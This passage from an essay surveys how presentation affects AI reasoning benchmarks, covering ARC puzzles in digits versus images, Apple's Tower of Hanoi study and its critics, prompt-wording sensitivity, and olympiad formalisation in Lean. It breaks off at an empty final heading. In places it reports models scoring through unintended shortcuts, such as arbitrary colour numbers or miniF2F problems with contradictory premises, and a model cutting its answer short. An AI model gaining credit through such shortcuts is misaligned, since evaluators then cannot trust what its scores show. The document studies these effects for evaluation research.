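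In one example, q a h v changes to q a h m. GPT-4 wrote a short program that replaced the letters with their positions, giving 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17. This makes the change from 15 to 17 obvious. Webb and colleagues similarly turned Raven's drawings into digits, but here the model chose the new representation and the evaluator supplied only the tool.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code, though. GPT-4 without code was prompted to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code had no such restriction and usually wrote out a long chain of reasoning. Either the code or the reasoning could have raised the score. Webb and colleagues needed a third condition, with written reasoning but no code, to separate the two effects.

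The errors are better evidence for the counting explanation. On one problem type, GPT-4 with code had to continue a sequence with the letter two places further on. It got nine out of ten problems wrong, each time assuming a gap of one instead of using code to measure the gap in the example. It answered the tenth correctly after measuring the gap. Ten problems is a very small sample, but the model had the chance to reason on each one.

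Code didn't help on every type of problem. GPT-4 scored zero out of 20 on problems that asked it to repair a sequence with one wrong letter. Webb and colleagues judged that 16 of those answers followed a different but valid rule, so a marker who accepted them would have given it 16 out of 20.

Low scores on the altered tests can't show that a model lacks analogical reasoning if it fails at finding the letters' positions. But people can find a letter's position in a list they have just read, and an evaluator who wants to know how a model will cope with unfamiliar material may reasonably count that as part of the task. Giving the model the tool makes the test measure something closer to analogy alone, but the test then no longer measures whether the model can do the whole task unaided.

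### Correct answers from unintended rules

Webb's group and their critics mostly used a model's answers to infer how it reasoned. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, again including Mitchell, also asked the model for the rule behind each answer.

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test made up of visual puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Language models usually receive each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9, one digit per colour. ConceptARC is an easier set of 480 puzzles in the same style, each built around a simple idea such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023)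 gives early scores of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4.

Beger and colleagues gave the puzzles to three newer models, as digits and as images:

| | Digits | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

The human score is lower than in 2023, presumably because Beger and colleagues counted only first attempts. o3 looks slightly better than people when it gets the puzzles as digits, but almost incapable of solving them when it gets images and no tools. Python helped with the images partly because o3 could use it to run computer-vision software on them.

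The rules that models state show why presenting puzzles as digits may overstate a model's ability. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule fits the examples, but it relies on colour numbers, which are arbitrary labels, and it led to a wrong answer. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a line. Claude's rule was to take the values that occur least often and pick the second smallest. This happened to give the right colour, so a marker who looked only at the grid would have credited Claude with understanding "middle". Assigning different numbers to the colours could break the rule without changing the picture.

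About 27% of o3's correct answers in the digit format came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people saw colours and had no numbers to exploit, and about 19% of their rules were too unclear to classify. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might take some of the same shortcuts.

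When puzzles are shown as images, accuracy can understate how often a model finds the right rule. A model may work out the rule but get no credit because it misjudges the width of the grid or puts an object one cell too far left. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Beger and colleagues found visual mistakes in 49% of o3's responses and 77% of Gemini's.

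These corrections narrow the gap between the two formats. If o3 gets credit only for correct answers with the intended rule, its score on digits (with Python) falls from 75.6% to about 55%. If it gets credit for every intended rule, even when its answer is wrong, its score on images rises to 40%. The gap shrinks from 46 points to about 15, though the smaller figure isn't a proper measurement because the two corrected scores use different standards.

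In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the rule a model stated matched the grid it produced, even when the grid was wrong. So the rules are probably connected to the answers, though a model could also produce a grid first and then find a rule that describes it. The rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, a rule received the same classification each time in only about 55% of cases. The percentages for a whole test are therefore more reliable than the classification for any one puzzle.

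### Changing only the symbols

A simpler check is to keep the text format and replace the digits with other characters: 0 becomes an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark, and so on. Every puzzle keeps the same structure and the same answer. Beger and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC under its current name) and its harder successor ARC-AGI-2. These are the averages of their two runs:

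| GPT-5.2 | Digits | Other symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 79.0% | 65.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23.0% | 15.1% |

They suspect that GPT-5.2 had trained on so many ARC puzzles in digits that it relied too heavily on them. A more general unfamiliarity with grids of punctuation marks would also explain the drop. Either way, roughly 14 points of the ARC-AGI-1 score depended on a choice of characters that should make no difference. Developers who want a high score already optimise this choice. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system whose builders compared nine ways of writing a grid as text before settling on comma-separated values.

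Evaluators can also catch unreliable rules by asking for more answers per puzzle, since a rule that works only by coincidence is much less likely to get ten grids right than one. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, partly because models may have trained on the original ConceptARC. They tested models with downloadable weights and presented the puzzles only as digits. The best model got 63.5% of the individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of the failures must be slips in applying a good rule, since one wrong cell in any of the ten grids is enough to fail a puzzle.

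### Whether the gap persists in 2026

The best models now solve nearly all of these puzzles when given the grids as digits. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% and 93.8%. A model can't score this high using rules that often fail on new grids, so the shortcuts that Beger and colleagues found must now be rarer or much more reliable. But these scores are weak evidence of how the models would do with pictures.

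Most of the 2026 comparisons still favour text, by very different margins. The smallest gaps come from Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *ARCANA*, who wrote 200 ARC-style puzzles based on real-world things such as melting ice and rings on a pole:

| | Digits | With images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9% | 18.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.2% | 5.7% |

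This is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 handles pictures almost as well as digits, because the image condition also used a different prompt, which encouraged the model to look for an analogy. Chen and colleagues describe the condition as adding visual inputs, so the models may still have had the digits too. GPT-5.2 solved 48.3% of the puzzles in at least one of the two conditions, which suggests that the formats suited different puzzles, although extra attempts alone would raise that figure somewhat.

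Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on Raven-style matrices. The models did better with text than with images, while people scored about 43% on the text version and 81% on an image version from earlier research. Webb's finding that people did equally well in both forms came from a very different kind of text. In this study, each cell contained a string of characters, and a rule might concern the number of vowels or whether the characters were in order. The items also differed between the two formats, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of format.

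Another test in the same study gives a cleaner comparison. The model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without wasting moves, and at every turn it receives a list of all its earlier moves, so it doesn't have to memorise them. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 with images alone and 0.989 when the researchers added text. According to Haznitrama and colleagues, the text made the existing information about the boxes easier to use without adding any new information.

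Adding a picture to a text puzzle can lower a model's score. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-32B, a model from Alibaba, solved 10.2% of a set of spatial puzzles from text alone, but 2.8% when it received the text and a picture of each puzzle. The text was still available, so a model that could ignore the picture would not have scored lower.

Text isn't always the easier format. In *VisGym* (2026), GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high when it received a task drawn in text characters instead of an image. But on a puzzle about equations made of matchsticks, every model did substantially better with the image, probably because large numerals drawn in text characters come out distorted. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested 16 models on learning visual categories. Two of them, Qwen3-VL 2B and Gemma 4 12B, scored lower with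 a correct written list of each picture's attributes than with the picture itself. For those two, the text score doesn't isolate reasoning from vision, because the written list added difficulties of its own.

None of these comparisons includes GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. Most models tested in both formats still showed the gap, but it may have narrowed considerably in the newest ones.

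## Question wording, layout and required answer format

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that leading reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, stopped solving some simple puzzles once the puzzles passed a certain size. The test was entirely in text, so the models had no drawings to decode. The researchers concluded that the models had hit a limit in their reasoning, but critics blamed the questions and the required answer format.

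### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues wanted puzzles that they could make harder one notch at a time without changing the basic task. They used four:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another peg, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one gap, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
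| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat; no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too | 11 moves for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n lettered blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with n |

The prompt gave the rules, a small solved example and the required answer format. For the Tower of Hanoi, a model had to list every move as three numbers. For example, [1, 0, 2] meant "take disc 1 from peg 0 to peg 2". A simulator then played through the list and accepted any legal route to the goal, but one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

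Most of the experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, along with versions of both that answer without long reasoning first. Each model attempted each problem size 25 times without tools, and these models could use up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, and almost none with eight, which takes 255. The reasoning models also wrote less working as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, although they were well under their output limit. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, took the results as further evidence that such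 models can't reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training.

### The length of the answer

To move n discs, a solver has to move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves. But a programmer can write the method in a few lines that work for any number of discs.

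Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write down one move. The table applies that estimate to several sizes. It also gives the chance of a perfect list if a model gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time, with every move equally risky:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Perfect list at 99% per move | Perfect list at 99.9% per move |
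|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

With 13 or more discs, the list of moves alone is too long for a 64,000-token answer, so failing at those sizes isn't evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs. But the limit can't explain a collapse in accuracy at eight discs, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens.

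Lawsen accepted that most models failed well before the limit and suggested that they were cutting their answers short. When someone else reran the puzzle, one model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may explain some failures, but a model that simply stopped early would leave a list of correct moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in an eight-disc puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50.

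Requiring a perfect list of moves seems to matter more. Each extra disc slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. A model that is 99% reliable on each move solves most five-disc puzzles and almost no ten-disc ones. On a graph, whole-puzzle scores appear to collapse suddenly, even though the model is no worse at choosing a move.

Claude's scores fell even faster than this. If it had solved 95% of the five-disc puzzles and kept the same error rate per move, it would have solved about two thirds of the eight-disc ones. So its mistakes must have become more frequent in larger puzzles, or later in long answers.

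Lawsen also changed the answer format, asking for a Lua function that would print the solution for 15 discs instead of a list of the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable percentages. The models evidently had a method for solving a puzzle with nearly 130 times as many moves as the eight-disc one. They may not have worked it out themselves, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and their training text very probably contained the program many times.

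To explain why they had ruled out tools, Shojaee and colleagues compared their test to an exam on integration by hand. Software would give the right answers, but the teacher wants to know what the student understands.

Asking a model for a program that solves a puzzle tests whether it knows the method. Asking for the full list of moves also tests whether it can apply the method for a long time without a mistake. A student who writes down a correct general method has arguably shown more understanding than one who carries it out 255 times, and few people could write out thousands of moves without a slip. An evaluator could reasonably want to measure either ability, but a model that scores zero on the list may still know the method.

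### Impossible river crossings

Lawsen objected that the original River Crossing experiments included unsolvable cases and counted them as failures. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people.

Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases too. They replied that the models they tested had mostly begun to fail at three pairs, where a solution exists and takes only 11 moves. The first mistake could come as early as the fourth move. The three-pair puzzle is small. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of possible arrangements of the people and boat across the two banks as 2²ⁿ⁺¹ for n pairs. For three pairs that is only 128, and many of those break the rules.

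Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The larger boat makes the puzzle far easier, so this does not completely reverse Apple's result. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so nobody has to leave their own agent. Repeating this moves all 100 pairs across in 197 crossings.

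The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such simple routine works. This gives some support to Shojaee and colleagues' claim that a boat for four changes the puzzle too much to test planning. But Gemini had little difficulty when the boat held two, including on the three-pair puzzle that Apple's models failed, so that failure may have been specific to those models.

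The long crossings also show that an answer of nearly 200 moves isn't too long in itself. How much a model has to keep track of between moves seems to matter more.

### Failures to carry out the steps

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested whether Gemini would do better on the Tower of Hanoi if it gave shorter answers. They asked for a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. They ran ten attempts at each size, and Gemini still began to fail at around eight discs. This is good evidence that the length of a single answer wasn't the whole problem, although the new format also required the model to work out the next moves from a half-finished position. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four discs. Their moves were mostly legal but looped without making progress.

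A different experiment, in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), kept the puzzle at ten discs and varied only how many moves the model had to write. The discs also had shuffled labels, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. The results fitted a formula for small random errors that accumulate, and the paper concluded that reasoning had not failed.

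Errors can be "random" even without the deliberate randomness with which models usually choose their words, because a model that always picks its most likely next word can still pick a wrong one. When Shojaee and colleagues switched that randomness off in DeepSeek-R1, the model failed slightly sooner. It solved practically none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18.2% with the randomness on.

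*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, March 2026), the newest of these reruns, tested GPT-5.2 and three other models on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping without tools. The prompt included the best strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. In one condition, the harness made a separate request for every move and supplied only the current position. This kept the model from being confused by its earlier working, but also from going back to correct a mistake.

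On the Tower of Hanoi, errors were spread fairly evenly across steps. In puzzles of up to 12 discs, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. At an 8% error rate, a list of thousands of moves would almost certainly contain a mistake, but a harness can query the model several times for the same step and take the most common answer. If errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong less than 2% of the time, and more votes reduce this further.

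In Checker Jumping, by contrast, models made almost no errors on most steps but got a few wrong more than half the time, and those few differed from model to model. Voting raises the error rate on such steps because the wrong answer usually wins. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved only 20% of the puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour but 100% of those with 14. The larger puzzle is nominally harder, but its path presumably avoided the positions where the model usually failed.

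Pushkin and Abbé then changed the harness so that, when the model's first answers disagreed, it prompted the model for eight steps at a time and combined the overlapping predictions. On puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 0% with single steps to 80%. The model and the strategy in the prompt stayed the same, so the harness accounts for the whole gain. They ran GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, and a higher one might have reduced the need for the new harness.

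These results support part of what each side said in 2025. The models failed at steps they had instructions for, even when no answer was very long, so critics can't blame the whole collapse on a bad test. But errors on particular steps are a narrower problem than a general inability to reason, and some changes to the request format removed most of these errors.

Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues for a more basic limit. Across twelve models, unaided accuracy on tasks that required tracking a changing state fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 steps. On one test, models scored 76–94% with tools and 17–42% with written reasoning alone. In Yiu's formula, errors become more frequent as steps accumulate, which fits how steeply Claude's performance collapsed. Extra training on ideal solutions added less than three percentage points, which Yiu takes as support for the view that the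 models' design imposes a ceiling.

A universal ceiling of about 30 steps is hard to reconcile with Gemini's long river crossings, or with Apple's finding that models often got through about 100 moves of a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi. The ceiling probably depends on how much of the state changes at each step. These studies all predate GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which may well get further.

### Four effects of changing a prompt

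Arguments about the puzzles often treat very different changes to a prompt as if they were the same. It helps to separate them by what a higher score would suggest:

| Effect of the change | Example | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Adds information | Including the solution method | The evaluator did some of the work |
| Clarifies the task | Deleting "minimum" when any valid solution will pass | The old wording hid some of the model's ability |
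| Alters only the surface | Labelling options "(1)" instead of "A:" | The model or the marking is sensitive to something irrelevant |
| Changes the work of answering | Asking for a program instead of 32,767 moves | The old format tested something extra |

Adding information to a prompt helps only if the model lacks it. Shojaee and colleagues added the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising, since following a method should take much less work than discovering one. But Lawsen's test suggests that leading models already knew the method, in which case the prompt gave them no new information.

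To answer this objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no meaningful improvement. However, the method they supplied was a search procedure that tries every possible slide and jump and backs up after a dead end. It doesn't specify which move to make, so it adds little to the rules, and following it might take more work than solving the puzzle some other way. Pushkin and Abbé gave their models the winning strategy and still found failures. Their experiment therefore supports Apple's claim about execution better than Apple's own test on this puzzle does.

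The "minimum" example comes from Blocks World. According to Lawsen, the original prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", but the simulator accepted any valid sequence. Finding a reasonably short solution is easy for a computer, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. A model that followed the instruction could spend most of its effort shortening its solution, which would not raise its score. The revised version of Apple's paper prints the prompt without "minimum". Running both prompts on the same model would show how much the word affected the score.

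A clarification can become a hint. "Any valid sequence will do" only describes how answers are marked, but "a valid sequence exists" would have given the model information about the solution in River Crossing, where some of the original puzzles had none. An evaluator can check for this by asking whether the new sentence rules out any answers that the old prompt left open.

### Option labels, spacing and strict marking

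Changing a question's formatting without changing its meaning should not affect a model's accuracy, but for a while it seemed to have a very large effect. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that varying details such as capital letters, colons and spacing could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That was the largest difference they found, and it came from LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from Meta, so it is weak evidence of the typical effect, even among models of that time.

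Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this sensitivity came from how answers were marked. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with each question worded 12 ways. One benchmark was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles. Just changing its option labels from "A:" to "(1)" had reversed the ranking of four models.

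Evaluators often mark multiple-choice tests by counting the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without letting it write one. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. Hua and colleagues then let the models write their answers and had another model judge whether each one matched the correct answer in meaning. The standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the wordings fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

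This comparison changes two things at once on the multiple-choice tests. The model writes an answer instead of just assigning probabilities to the options, and the marking is more flexible. So some of the original instability may have come from how the model had to answer rather than from marking mistakes.

The results on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, are more direct evidence about marking because the models wrote answers under both methods. The ordinary marking software could recognise equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and its rankings were about as consistent (0.959) as those from the judging model (0.965). An evaluator therefore doesn't necessarily need an AI judge if the software accepts correct answers in different forms.

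Hua and colleagues also had people mark some of the answers, which revealed more sensitivity to wording than the average scores do. For each benchmark, the markers saw one model's answers to 50 questions in all 12 wordings. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of questions received the same verdict in every wording. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, only 52% did. The models ran without deliberate randomness, so most of these differences probably came from the wording. When the wording changes, a model may start getting one question right and another wrong, which barely affects its benchmark score but matters a good deal to someone who asks a single question once.

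The models in that study were small or are now old. In a more recent Google DeepMind test, *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions on tasks such as counting objects in a picture or following a rule. The questions come in groups of four close variants that differ in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on the stricter measure.

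Wording may account for little of that drop. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Some variants also change the objects, which makes them different questions. Across the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and a new layout can make a picture harder to read.

Kelly and colleagues also chose their original questions partly because at least one of five recent models had failed them in four attempts, so the failure rate is higher than it would be on easy questions in general. For the best current models, rewording a simple text question probably has a much smaller effect than the drop from 97% to 86%.

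Beger and colleagues' ARC test, which replaced digits with punctuation marks, isolates the effect of surface form better. Strict marking probably doesn't explain GPT-5.2's lower scores on the punctuation version, because both versions required an exact grid. Recent models may perform well when a question is reworded in English but still depend heavily on familiar notation.

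## Olympiad mathematics: who translates the problem

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours. Most of the problems require a full proof. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AI systems reached silver-medal standard after people rewrote the problems in special notations. A year later, AI systems reached gold-medal standard from the official text. The two results suggest that human translation became unnecessary, but it is hard to tell from them how much it helped in 2024.

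### AlphaGeometry's restricted language

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems about points, lines and circles. A symbolic engine applied fixed rules to the given facts until it reached the goal or had nothing left to deduce. If it ran out of deductions before reaching the goal, a small language model proposed an auxiliary construction, such as a new point, and the engine tried again.

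For example, suppose the system has to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine fails on its own. The language model then adds the midpoint D of BC, which splits the triangle into two with matching sides, and the engine can finish the proof. D isn't in the problem statement, so adding it is creative in McCarthy's sense, much like thinking of the colours on the chessboard.

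The engine also did algebra by writing facts about angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations. From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it could work out that b = d, because b and d are both halfway between a and c.

AlphaGeometry couldn't read ordinary English. People first rewrote each problem in a language with a fixed list of constructions. Here is a problem from the 2004 olympiad, with the translation put back into words:

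| Original problem | Translation |
|---|---|
| ABC is an acute triangle with AB ≠ AC | ABC is a triangle |
| O is the midpoint of BC | O is the midpoint of BC |
| The circle with diameter BC meets the sides AB and AC at M and N | M is on line AB and N is on line AC, and both are on the circle around O through B |
| The bisectors of angles BAC and MON meet at R | R is on both bisectors |
| Prove that the circle through B, M and R and the circle through C, N and R share a point on the side BC | P is on both circles; prove that P, B and C are on one line |

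The last row changes the most. Both circles already pass through R, so the translator defines P as their other intersection. A contestant has to choose how to define the shared point, and could instead take the point where the bisector from A meets BC and prove that both circles pass through it. The translated statement is also slightly weaker. As Trinh and colleagues note, the original requires P to lie between B and C, whereas AlphaGeometry only had to prove that P lies on line BC. The system did find that the translated theorem holds even if O isn't the midpoint of BC, which the problem's wording obscures.

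Trinh and colleagues tested several solvers on 30 olympiad problems from 2000 onwards:

| Solver | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing proofs in English | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique and the previous best | 10 |
| Symbolic engine without the new algebra | 7 |
| Symbolic engine | 14 |
| Engine with constructions proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with constructions from human-written rules | 18 |
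| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine beat the previous best without a language model. Adding AlphaGeometry's own model solved 11 more problems, while adding GPT-4 in its place solved only one more, so the gain came from a model trained for this job. The researchers trained it on 100 million proofs, which they generated by giving the engine random diagrams.

The model solved seven more problems than the human-written rules did, and better rules might have closed that gap. A later system, HAGeo, uses hand-written rules instead of a language model to propose midpoints, reflections and intersections, and *AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that it also reaches gold-medal level. But *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) explains that HAGeo still starts from problems written in a geometry-specific language.

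These ablations can't measure the value of the translation, because every solver that used the engine received translated problems. GPT-4's score of zero doesn't measure it either, because GPT-4 had to write whole proofs without the engine.

The language also determined which problems were in the test. It could express only 75% of the olympiad's geometry problems, even after Trinh and colleagues set aside combinatorial ones. That implies about 40 eligible problems, of which AlphaGeometry solved about 63%, compared with 83% of the 30 that it could receive. Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, had a broader language. *Gold-Medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that coverage of the 2000–2024 geometry problems rose from 66% to 88%. (The starting figure is lower than 75%, presumably because the two papers counted different sets of problems.)

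This narrow language suits geometry because nearly everything in a typical problem is a constructible point, line or circle. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) points out that the language would be of little use in more advanced mathematics, where it is often necessary to state that an object exists without saying how to construct it.

### AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad

For the 2024 contest, Google DeepMind paired AlphaGeometry 2 with AlphaProof, which worked in Lean, a general language for mathematics. Lean includes a program that checks every step of a proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) gave the details in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

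At each step, AlphaProof received the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A neural network suggested commands, Lean carried them out or rejected them, and a search procedure selected which approaches to continue. On a hard problem, the system also generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those it could prove or disprove. Besides stating the problem clearly, formalisation therefore gave AlphaProof reliable feedback on every step, which a contestant writing on paper doesn't get.

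AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including P6, the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. All four solutions received full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's final proofs took two to three days of computation, which would have exceeded the contest's time limit.

People formalised the five non-geometry problems after their release, as Google DeepMind (2024) disclosed when it announced the result. The judges accepted this because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the formal statements. Formalising the problems took more work than translating them would have, though Hubert and colleagues compare it to giving contestants the paper in their native language. The experts tried to formalise P5, one of the combinatorics problems, but did not succeed within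 the first day.

But a side experiment suggests that human translation wasn't essential to the score. The researchers also gave the problems to their automatic formaliser, a version of Google's Gemini. It correctly translated P1, P2 and P6, the three that AlphaProof solved. Someone still had to recognise that these translations were correct, and the formaliser wasn't reliable in general. On 50 earlier olympiad problems, its first attempt was right 60% of the time overall and 33% in combinatorics.

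AlphaProof was also weakest in combinatorics. On older olympiad problems that experts had already formalised, it solved 76% in number theory, 73% in algebra and 20% in combinatorics. Better translation from English couldn't have raised the combinatorics figure much. Lean itself may suit combinatorics less well, though, because formal statements about games and arrangements tend to be long and AlphaProof had to search for proofs in that notation.

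### What a formaliser decides

Joseph Myers, one of the two judges of AlphaProof's solutions, later published advice on writing olympiad problems in Lean. Many of these problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, Myers illustrates the difficulty this creates with a joke olympiad problem dated 1637: for which whole numbers n are there positive integers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ? The answer is 1 and 2, and proving it means proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

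In what Myers calls easy mode, the formal statement contains the answer, and the solver has to prove that the set of such n is {1, 2}. In standard mode, the answer is left blank, and the solver can fill it in with "the set of all n for which such a, b and c exist". Lean accepts this because any set equals itself, so a person has to check that the solver has answered the problem rather than restated it.

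Wieser (2024), a member of the AlphaProof team, confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion among Lean users, that the system had received problem statements without the answers. Some readers had seen the answers in the theorem statements of the published proofs and suspected that people had supplied them. P6 asks for the smallest possible value of a number c, and the published theorem already contained the value 2.

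Hubert and colleagues report that the Gemini model, which could run Python and had some hand-written examples in its prompt, generated 500 candidate answers per problem. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for P1 and 98% for P2, but only 7% for P6, which would have left hundreds if the candidates were all different. For every problem that needed an answer, the correct one was among the 500. So the system found the answers itself, although it needed two models to do so.

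According to *The formal-imo benchmark*, Google DeepMind's Lean collection of past olympiad problems includes the answers that contestants would have had to find. AlphaProof's best score on the collection was 58.3%, but its task on those problems was probably easier than in the live contest.

A formaliser must also handle what Myers calls junk values. Lean gives every division a result, so 1 divided by 0 is 0, and in the natural numbers 3 − 5 is also 0. A careless translation can turn a true theorem into a false one, and Myers mentions an AI system that hit such an error in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark. Other mistakes make a problem too easy. Hubert and colleagues found miniF2F problems whose assumptions contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a system could get credit for these problems without doing the intended mathematics.

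Games are especially hard to formalise. In P5 from 2024, a snail tries to cross a board with hidden monsters, and contestants have to find the fewest attempts that guarantee success. The formaliser has to define a strategy so that each move depends only on what the snail has discovered so far. If the definition lets the strategy use the monsters' positions from the start, the answer becomes one instead of three.

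Myers's general rule is that a formal statement should reflect the whole original problem and include nothing that contestants have to work out. For example, a problem about neighbouring squares shouldn't become a problem about networks unless the original is clearly about networks, even if networks would help solve it. By this standard, describing the mutilated chessboard as points joined by lines would give too much away.

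### Gold medals from the official text

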